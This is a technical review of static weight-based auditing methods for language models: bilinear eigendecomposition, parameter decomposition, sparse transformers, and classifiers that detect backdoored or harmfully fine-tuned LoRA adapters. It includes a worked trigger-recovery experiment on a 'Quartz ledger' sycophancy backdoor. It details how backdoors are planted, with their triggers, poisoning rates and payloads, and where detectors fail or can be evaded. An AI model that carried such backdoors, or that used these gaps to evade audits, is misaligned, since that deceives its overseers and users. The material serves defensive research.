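Consider a neuron whose two readings are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both mix the inputs, so neither set of weights is informative by itself. Their product is

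(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

and therefore Q = [1, 0; 0, −1]. The eigenvector (1, 0) has eigenvalue +1, and (0, 1) has eigenvalue −1. The first input raises the output, the second lowers it, and they do not interact. For x = (3, 1), the neuron computes 4 × 2 = 8, and the eigenvectors give 9 − 1 = 8. Squaring removes the sign, so x₁ = −3 has the same effect as x₁ = 3.

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, they used each digit's output vector as the chosen direction. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were sizable. The strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke in different positions, and some with negative eigenvalues detected shapes that rule out a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The method also revealed overfitting in a network trained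 without added noise, where some eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, the researchers used these eigenvectors to design a mask that caused misclassifications.

In deeper language models, vocabulary vectors suit only the last layers, so Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which required data and running the full model. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that reverses sentiment. One feature activates when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that promote negative words, and then promotes positive words such as "good". Two eigenvectors approximated this feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

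They also tested features more broadly in models of 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

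At this scale, models with bilinear layers are almost as capable as models with SwiGLU, the layer type in many current models. With the same amount of data, a small bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. With the same training time, the gap almost disappeared. Existing models would have to be converted. Pearce and colleagues converted one with 1.1 billion parameters by fine-tuning it, which raised its loss by about 0.05. If an auditor converted a suspect model this way, the fine-tuning might also alter the behavior under investigation.

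### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition is a search for a better way to divide a trained network's weights without changing the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three aims: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each piece should be simple. Singular value decomposition also produces simple pieces that add up to the original weights, but it ignores which inputs use them. It also can't produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and a matrix in superposition may contain more mechanisms than that.

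Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025 with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. According to Apollo Research, it largely separated the known mechanisms of three toy networks. It needed a lot of tuning, however, and it mixed some mechanisms together, perhaps because of its rule for selecting the highest-scoring pieces. Each piece also took as much memory as the whole network. The stochastic version used much smaller pieces and tested which ones an input needed by weakening others at random. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the most damaging changes. This work, from the company Goodfire, was the first to decompose a whole transformer language model. Its training procedure has five main steps:

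1. Write each weight matrix as W = Σ U(c)V(c)ᵀ + Δ. Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction, V(c), and writes one direction, U(c). The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. Run the original model on sample text. A second network uses the model's internal states to predict how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Give each subcomponent a strength between its importance and 1. A necessary one stays at full strength, while a removable one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
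4. Run the model with these altered weights and penalize any change in its output probabilities. Choose some strengths at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
5. Penalize the total importance, so that each input needs few subcomponents. Add a penalty for subcomponents that many inputs need, which helps to break up those that combine separate mechanisms.

Training repeats the procedure, adjusting the subcomponents and the second network but not the original weights.

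The fourth step guards against false explanations. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test would count both as unnecessary, even though removing only one changes the score. Without the stricter test, the procedure could also create a separate subcomponent for every training text and reproduce the model's outputs without explaining how the model computes them.

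### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. The decomposition had 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed about 205 of them for an average token. Many had recognizable roles, such as detecting the word "it" or predicting a closing bracket. In the attention layers, most subcomponents spanned several heads, so a method that examines one head at a time could miss part of a computation.

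The description is incomplete. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents rated as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training. Some supposedly unnecessary subcomponents also matter in combination. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 if they match.

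A small circuit can mislead if a faithfulness test removes everything outside it in only one way. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". Running only six subcomponents raised this to 0.90. Some of them carry information about gender forward from "princess", and others respond to "lost" and promote pronouns. But when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging strengths for the subcomponents outside this circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. They needed 150 subcomponents for a circuit chosen to withstand the search, and they did not try to explain all of it.

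They also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one subcomponent, which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They had deliberately chosen an easy case here too.

Most of this work requires running the full model on large amounts of text. Once the subcomponents have been found, an auditor can calculate from the weights how strongly a query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent, but Bushnaq and colleagues still used data to determine whether the interaction raised or lowered attention.

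### Decomposing only the relevant part

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs. The method also trains on ordinary text, because training on the chosen inputs alone would leave the subcomponents arbitrary in every direction those inputs do not use, and removing one could then damage unrelated behavior. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without relying on the remainder Δ, while on ordinary text Δ stays at full strength and accounts for everything the subcomponents do not.

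Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the mechanisms that the same four-layer model uses to process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language tested.

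A second experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The method found 248 subcomponents from ordinary text and just two Python examples, the common import lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to either line stopped the model from completing that line, with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents made the model write "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". The swap is stronger evidence that the subcomponents reflect the model's mechanism, since the training procedure did not optimize for it.

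The subcomponents are not always reproducible or complete. Two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starts produced input directions with an average best-match similarity of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. Targeted decompositions of the two import lines agreed more closely. The targeted method missed many of the duplicate mechanisms in a toy model trained to learn the same copying task twice, and the CSS experiment showed signs of the same problem. An auditor who removed an unwanted mechanism might therefore leave a working copy behind.

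### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers use decomposition to try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each part then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace. To isolate the circuit for a task, they replaced the activity of other parts with its average over the training data. Both the training and this pruning require data and running the full model.

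According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, sparser models are easier to interpret but perform worse, and larger models improve this tradeoff. They also describe a 2026 replication by Drori, which found that the small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to the model's actual computation. An auditor cannot apply the method to an existing ordinary model, because the developer has to train the model to be sparse from the start.

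Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights have simple explanations. They ran the model with and without one weight set to zero and collected the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each predicting where the weight matters.

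To score a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function predicted that it mattered, and then only where the function predicted that it did not. A function passed if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, the second recovered no more than 25%, and the function applied to at most half of all positions. In one sparse model, for example, removing a weight changed the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" recovered all of the effect.

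An explanation can fit one text by chance, so the study repeated the test on ten separate samples. Under the strictest measure, a weight counted only if its average score passed reliably.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the explanation | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
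| Drori's sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model with the same architecture | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the feed-forward layers. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity still left about 90% of the nonzero weights, and about three-quarters of those with large effects, without a reliable explanation. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had higher rates.

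This kind of explanation describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Most of the successful functions only checked for particular tokens, but they could still be informative. For example, one neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights included separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. The functions could not easily express conditions such as being inside an open quotation, and they could not express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

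### Planted and harmful mechanisms

None of these studies reports finding a backdoor or a harmful disposition. The closest case is a puzzle Casper published in 2023, which involved finding the hidden labeling rule an image classifier had been trained on. The classifier answered "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of the digit 1 or its negative. Earlier researchers solved the puzzle using the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same rule. Its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the picture.

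This is a static discovery of a planted rule, but the conditions were favorable. The network was tiny, its architecture made it readable, and the rule determined every answer, unlike a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain its trigger.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model treats male pronouns as the default, which would be a milder unwanted disposition. When they ran the princess sentence using only the six subcomponents that had predicted "his" for a prince, the model again predicted "his". This evidence is weak because circuits this small failed the researchers' own stricter test.

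The import experiment shows that decomposition can isolate a link between a specific phrase and a specific output, and a simple backdoor is also a link of this kind. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey knew the phrase in advance. If an unknown trigger never appeared in the sample text, the mechanism behind it would have no visible effect there, and the training procedure would not encourage a separate subcomponent for it. Tests of individual weights have the same limitation, since they measure each weight's effect on sample text.

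The search is easier if an auditor already knows which behavior to look for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study in which Orgad and colleagues started from harmful outputs in ordinary language models and traced them to a small set of weights.

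## Classifiers for fine-tuned adapters and checkpoints

Parameter decomposition, which is meant to explain how a network works, takes a lot of computation and sample text. Checking thousands of uploads to a hub requires a faster method, so several researchers have trained classifiers that take a weight difference and return a label, such as "clean" or "backdoored", without running the model. Most of this work covers LoRA adapters, but some covers full checkpoints, which are saved copies of all of a model's weights.

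### The arithmetic of an adapter

Developers usually multiply the product BA, which a LoRA adapter adds to a frozen weight matrix, by a scaling factor:

ΔW = (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that the developer chooses before training. Some papers leave out the factor α/r. If the rank and α are both 1, B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (1, 3), then

ΔW = [2, 6; 1, 3]

and the change in the output is always a multiple of (2, 1), whatever the input. An adapter of rank r can change a matrix's output in at most r independent directions.

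A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix in Llama-2 7B has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as the matrix.

This small update is convenient to screen. An auditor does not have to subtract the base weights to get it, and adapters for the same base model have updates of the same shape, whatever their rank. Its singular values take little compute to find, because the auditor can reduce the 4,096-by-4,096 product BA to a 16-by-16 matrix with the same nonzero singular values. Detectors usually work with BA rather than with A and B separately, because different pairs of A and B can give the same product, as can different pairs of matrices in an attention head.

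### Twenty numbers from one layer

A backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore expected one strong direction to dominate a poisoned update. They compute five statistics of ΔW for each of the query, key, value and output matrices. In the table below, σ₁ is the largest singular value, and pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum. The two example updates have equal overall size, but one has singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 1.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

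| Statistic | Definition | Evenly spread update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 1 | 1.9 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σ σᵢ²) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Concentration | p₁ | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Entropy (evenness of the spread) | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Kurtosis | Average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by their squared variance | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

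Kurtosis is high when most entries of the matrix are close to the average and a few are extreme.

The classifier is a logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold lies a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score in a validation set. If the two groups overlap, a standard formula sets the threshold instead, balancing false positives against false negatives.

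With all 20 numbers, the detector was 100% accurate on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. No single statistic did as well. The best was kurtosis in Llama (average AUC of 0.98 over the four matrices), concentration in Qwen (0.83) and entropy in Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size were the weakest in every model.

All these adapters had rank 16 at layer 21. They apparently changed only that layer, since the paper calls the others "non-finetuned". Many public adapters, however, change every layer.

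### Backdoor or training recipe

A classifier can separate two groups of adapters by any consistent difference in their training. The clean adapters in this study came from eight datasets, covering tasks such as coding, arithmetic and question answering. The poisoned ones had one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. The paper does not state where the rest of the poisoned adapters' training data came from, or whether their training settings matched those of the clean adapters. If the poisoned adapters shared another feature that the clean ones lacked, the classifier could have reached 100% by detecting that feature. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the calibration set, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would catch adapters with a different trigger.

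Some evidence suggests that the classifier detects the backdoor itself. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues projected the strongest direction of the output-matrix update in Llama onto the vocabulary. In clean adapters, no form of the payload word "HACKED" appeared among the top 20 tokens. In adapters with 5% poisoned data, one ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned data, the word was almost always absent, yet the classifier still detected those adapters. The 20 statistics may be more sensitive than the word list, or they may partly reflect the training recipe.

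Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* controls for the training recipe much better. Lelle trained 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same task, recognizing prompt injections (text written to hijack a language model). The backdoor made an adapter label an injection as harmless if the text began with a trigger, which was a particular technical citation. All the adapters had the same settings and 546 ordinary training examples. The 30 poisoned ones also had 15 to 24 examples containing the trigger.

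One of Lelle's 19 statistics, which measures how much the size of the update varies across the adapter's 196 matrices, perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. This is good evidence that a backdoor can leave a static trace, although the lowest value for a poisoned adapter was only about 1% above the highest for a clean one.

The trace differed from the one Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected. Lelle's measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle considers the idea of a dominant direction decisively rejected. That conclusion seems too strong, because low entropy is also a sign of concentration, and the average entropy of the feed-forward updates had an AUC of 0.92.

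### Learning from the raw updates

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) feeds the weight updates directly to a neural network instead of using hand-chosen statistics. For Llama-2 7B, it stacks the query and value updates from all 32 layers into 64 matrices, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer compresses this input, and a small network then produces the label.

The classifiers were trained and tested on a collection of 13,300 adapters built for the purpose, usually with 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters per setting. For the main classification tasks, both kinds were trained on samples of the same dataset, so a classifier could not succeed by recognizing the task. The classifiers were 98% to 100% accurate on held-out adapters from the same setting, for seven base models with up to 13 billion parameters. A classifier trained on only 100 adapters reached 97%.

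Results were much worse for kinds of backdoor missing from the training set. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger on a news-classification task: an inserted sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Each cell below gives accuracy, then AUC.

| Tested on | Trained on inserted sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on writing style |
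|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98%, 1.00 | 50%, 0.67 | 61%, 0.85 | 50%, 0.72 |
| Rare word | 54%, 0.85 | 100%, 1.00 | 57%, 0.83 | 50%, 0.80 |
| Sentence structure | 54%, 0.89 | 50%, 0.72 | 99%, 1.00 | 50%, 0.85 |
| Writing style | 64%, 0.97 | 50%, 0.66 | 95%, 0.99 | 100%, 1.00 |

Half of the test adapters were backdoored, so a classifier that gives every adapter the same label would be 50% accurate. The AUCs are well above chance, so the scores still helped distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the fourth kind of trigger to between 90% and 95% by training on the other three kinds together, changing the training objective and averaging the weights of three classifiers.

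Changing the fine-tuning method could completely reverse a classifier's ranking of adapters. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts matrix rank during training. When Sun and colleagues applied a classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters to AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC was 0.00, so every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters had 100% accuracy, although their backdoors worked on only 11% of inputs containing the trigger. The label evidently reflects what was in the training data, even if the model barely learned the behavior.

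Sun and colleagues also found that an attacker with a copy of the detector could evade it, usually at some cost to the backdoor.

### Detection across model sizes

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The statistic with a perfect AUC at 1.5 billion parameters fell to 0.645. The best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of 0.697 and detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters with no false positives.

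The drop occurred even though the larger model's backdoors were stronger. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller model, yet these adapters had the same average value of the statistic as the clean ones. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but only about a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one. Lelle suggests that the larger model had already learned more about the task and so needed smaller changes.

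A threshold can also fail within a single base model when the adapter rank changes. At 1.5 billion parameters, the threshold for rank-16 adapters detected no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can manage this by reading the rank from the adapter's files and calibrating the threshold for it.

On Llama 3.2 1B, four of the statistics separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but the best statistic for the small Qwen model was close to chance. The perfect scores are weak evidence because a meaningless statistic would separate three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

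Running the model worked better across model sizes. Lelle's behavioral test puts a fixed set of phrases in front of prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. With the threshold from the small Qwen model, it flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters tested and passed the clean one. However, the phrases included citations similar to the trigger, which an auditor might not think to try.

The decline at 7B may be specific to simple summary statistics. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which learns from the whole update, had an accuracy of 99.7% on Llama-2 13B. It was trained on 400 adapters, all with one kind of backdoor.

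Which matrices a detector examines also matters. In Lelle's small Qwen adapters, poisoning enlarged the feed-forward updates more than the attention updates. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices. A language model judged them from a summary of their weights, which included a table about a feed-forward block, and flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters.

### Recognizing a training objective

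Fine-tuning can change a model's preferences as well as add backdoors. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether weights also reveal what a developer trained a model to prefer. The study used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten healthy adapters were trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen were trained on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, eight to prefer the more harmful answer and six to prefer the less helpful one. Most of the rest were made without training, by writing a chosen direction directly into the weights.

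Paul's classifier uses the size and spread of each update's singular values and compares its leading directions with those of an average healthy adapter. It achieved an AUC of 1.00 in all six comparisons between pairs of groups. In five of these, the groups also differed in how Paul had produced them, so the classifier may have detected that difference instead. The sixth, between harmful and unhelpful preferences, used the same method for both groups, but its test set had only five adapters. If these were three of one kind and two of the other, random scores would give an AUC of 1.00 one time in ten.

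In a separate analysis that supports the result, Paul found the main axis of variation among the weight differences of the preference-trained adapters, without using their labels. This axis separated the two objectives completely and had almost no correlation with the length of training. But the two groups were trained on different prompts as well as different preferences, so the axis might reflect the subject matter of the prompts.

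Paul also measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests. The average was 11% for healthy adapters, 27% for those trained to prefer harmful answers and 15% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across these 24 adapters. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between healthy and altered adapters, because nearly all the altered ones had scores close to 1, however harmful they were.

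The classifier did not transfer to the adapters made without training. It scored them all lower than every preference-trained adapter. This may not be a fair test, since the adapters made without training caused the model to produce gibberish.

### Measuring harmful fine-tuning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, separate the objective from the subject matter more carefully. Their method, TRACE, compares a weight difference with two reference updates for the same base model. To make the references, the auditor fine-tunes the base model many times: on harmful answers, on refusals of harmful requests, and on ordinary tasks. The average update from harmful training is the harmful reference, μ(C). The harmless reference, μ(N), is the midpoint between the averages for refusals and ordinary tasks. TRACE then finds the nonnegative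 amounts of each reference that best reproduce the suspect update:

ΔW ≈ γ(C) μ(C) + γ(N) μ(N)

score = γ(C) / (γ(C) + γ(N))

If the best fit uses one part of the harmful reference and three parts of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. The score is useful for ranking models but does not estimate the share of harmful training data. For example, Qwen3-32B models trained without harmful data had an average score of 0.15.

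Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 examples at a time, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the TRACE score was about 0.99 in each model and 0.96 in Qwen3-32B. TRACE separated models with 5% harmful data from models with none at an AUC of 0.995. The AUC was 0.72 when only one of the 100 examples was harmful.

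The most informative experiment trained models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts in the same order, with the same seed and settings, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished the complying models from the refusing ones with an AUC of 0.988, so exposure to harmful prompts cannot explain the result. However, the refusals came from fixed templates while the harmful answers varied, so TRACE may partly detect varied text. Training the refusing models on varied safe answers would be a stricter control.

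The references remained useful for models trained on data from other sources and for models trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. An auditor needs only about four to eight reference runs per objective, but must have harmful training data and repeat the work for every base model. The score also had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.93 with how often attacks on the models succeeded. Among models with the same objective and amount of training, the correlation was much weaker, and in Mistral it was slightly negative.

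TRACE worked poorly on backdoors. With the original references, the AUC averaged over four models was 0.23, so backdoored models mostly scored lower than clean ones. Adding references that contained the same kind of backdoor raised the average to 0.72, with results ranging from 0.56 in OLMo to 0.99 in Qwen. An auditor would rarely have such references for an unknown backdoor.

In the same test, a version of PEFTGuard had an average AUC of 0.57 on a backdoor dataset for which Sun and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy. The two studies used different base models, adapter ranks and amounts of poisoned data. Bao and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, so these figures may understate what those methods can do.

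### Acting on a label

A label from one of these classifiers means that an update resembles one group of training runs more than another. It doesn't identify a trigger or a payload, so the auditor has no specific prompt to confirm it with, and an honest developer has no specific claim to refute. A flag is a reason to test an adapter more closely, but hardly enough to justify removing it from a hub. A "clean" label is even weaker evidence if the developer may have used a fine-tuning method or backdoor type the classifier has never seen.

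Apart from backdoors, compliance with harmful requests is the disposition with the best evidence, because of the matched pairs. The evidence that classifiers can recognize a preference for unhelpful answers comes from six adapters. Paul also made four adapters meant to flatter users, but they could not produce coherent text. None of these studies tested for deception or hidden goals.

Sometimes a moderator needs only a label. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) presents a method for detecting adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. The method, trained on harmless stand-in subjects, identifies an adapter's subject from the strongest direction of its update. It also identified subjects that appeared only in response to a trigger. Classifying the weights avoids generating illegal images, which a behavioral test of such an adapter would require.

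## An experiment in reading a backdoor's trigger from the weight change

When a classifier labels a model "backdoored", an auditor still doesn't know what to test, so Khilar tried to recover one word of the trigger phrase from the weights. The method needs no examples of backdoored models and never runs the suspect model.

### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with about 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. Many questions included a guess, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." A clean model learned to answer "Lima" anyway. The backdoored model did too, unless the question began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with the guess. This payload is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The backdoored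 model had an attack success rate of 1.00 and answered 88% of ordinary questions correctly.

Training also included five decoys, harmless phrases about as common as the trigger: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The model learned to answer honestly after all of them. Because of the decoys, a method could not succeed by finding just any phrase that often came before a question, since "tally" or "Basalt" would be a wrong answer.

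Khilar also froze the embedding matrix, so fine-tuning could not change any token's starting vector. An earlier method for the language model BERT found trigger words by looking for embedding vectors that had moved unusually far. Freezing the matrix removes that clue, so any trace of the trigger must be in the layers.

### From a weight change to a score

If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to "ledger", some of the matrices that read the residual stream should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. To measure this, Khilar needs the vector that normally enters each layer when the current token is "ledger". This vector is the token's normalized embedding only at the first layer.

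Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on each of its 49,152 tokens after five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", and averages the vectors that enter each layer. This takes about 246,000 short runs, or less than 15 minutes on one GPU. An auditor needs to do it only once for each base model. The score, which Khilar calls salience, is

salience(g, k) = average over the matrices in g of ‖ΔW x(g, k)‖

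Here k is a token and x(g, k) is its usual input vector. The group g is either the query, key and value matrices of one layer or the input matrices of its feed-forward layer. The bars denote vector length. In this method, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune, not those of the base model.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, use a similar measure on adapters for image generators, and their derivation helps explain why a repeated trigger leaves a trace. Each training example changes a matrix by roughly −η δ xᵀ. The vector x is the matrix's input, δ describes how the error depends on the matrix's output, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If a token appears in n examples, x is similar each time, and the changes add up:

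ΔW ≈ −η (δ₁ + … + δₙ) xᵀ

Applying this ΔW to another token's vector y gives a result proportional to x · y, so the effect is largest for the repeated token and tokens with similar vectors. If "coffee" were the trigger in the toy vocabulary of tea, coffee and rain, the relative effects would be 1 for "coffee", 0.8 for "tea" and 0.6 for "rain". The formula also suggests that a token must affect the answer consistently, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

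### Comparing each token with its usual score

Some tokens have high salience in any fine-tune, because their vectors lie along directions that fine-tuning the base model tends to change. When Khilar ranked all tokens by salience in two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. An auditor therefore can't identify the trigger just by picking the token with the highest salience.

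The remedy is to compare each token with its own usual score. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, which make ten pairs, and computes every token's salience in the weight difference between the two models in each pair. This gives a mean and a standard deviation for each token, which convert its salience in the suspect model into a standard score:

z(g, k) = (salience(g, k) − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

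The table below uses invented numbers to show how this changes the ranking.

| Token | Salience in the suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| tally | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2 |

"Capital" ranks first in the raw ranking, but it scores almost as high in clean models. "Ledger" has less than half the salience of "capital" but is far above its usual level.

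A trigger may leave a trace in only one layer, so the final step takes each token's highest standard score over the ten groups of matrices, two in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8:

score(k) = maximum over g of z(g, k)

The highest of ten scores tends to be large even in a clean model, so Khilar computes the same maximum for the pairs of clean models as a baseline. The method then returns the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. SmolLM2 splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":", so only "artz" and "ledger" could be correct answers, and the method returned "ledger".

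Standardization makes the method more reliable, but some triggers are readable without it. Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without standardization, and on three triggers tested both ways, the standardized ranking found all three and the raw ranking found none. But in other development tests, an early version that used raw salience found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2 and succeeded on all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models, though it failed on all three GPT-2-medium models.

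### Results on new triggers

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger phrases, wrote down the procedure, and then applied it unchanged to new phrases. A result counted as correct only if the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were SmolLM2 models (four phrases, two training runs each) and six were GPT-2-medium models (two phrases, three runs each). Chance can't explain this, since each vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. However, the 14 models cover only six phrases, each made of two words and a colon.

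The test was also not fully independent, because Khilar had developed the standardization partly on GPT-2 and had used its two phrases in experiments that helped determine which layers to scan. According to the paper, the four SmolLM2 phrases share no words with the development phrases, but there is some overlap, since the development phrases included "Quartz lantern" and "Violet ledger". The overlap probably matters little, because nothing in the procedure depends on particular words.

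The method also gave a correct answer for all six models in a third family, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar leaves these out of the total because Qwen learned the task poorly. Its clean models answered only 57% of ordinary questions correctly.

These results fit with the experiments by Dar and colleagues and by Bulut, which suggest that the condition that triggers a behavior shows up in the matrices that read from the stream. But Khilar scanned only matrices of that kind, so the experiment doesn't rule out traces of the trigger in the others.

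The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models kept out of the earlier steps, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six clean models in a further test also exceeded it, because Khilar had trained them with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false positives. But with only six clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

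### Trigger words and frequent words

Word frequency could also explain the result, because some decoys reuse the trigger's words. "Ledger" appears in three of the six phrases used in training (the trigger, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:"). "Quartz" also appears in three, but "tally", "Basalt" and the other decoy words appear in only one each. If the six phrases were equally common, each trigger word appeared three times as often as any word found only in a decoy. A method that merely found the most overrepresented word would also return a piece of "Quartz ledger".

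Liu and Zhang's results make this a serious possibility. In their adapters, the trigger token generally ranked higher when a larger share of the training prompts contained it.

Khilar's development tests suggest that frequency explains only part of the trace. One trigger contained the word "protocol". In comparisons with the base model, that word ranked between first and fifth for three backdoored models, 107th for a matched model trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th for a general clean model. In another test, where the reference model had also been trained on prompts with prefixes, the top candidate was a trigger word for four of six phrases and a decoy word for the other two. A better control would include a harmless word that appears as often as the trigger words.

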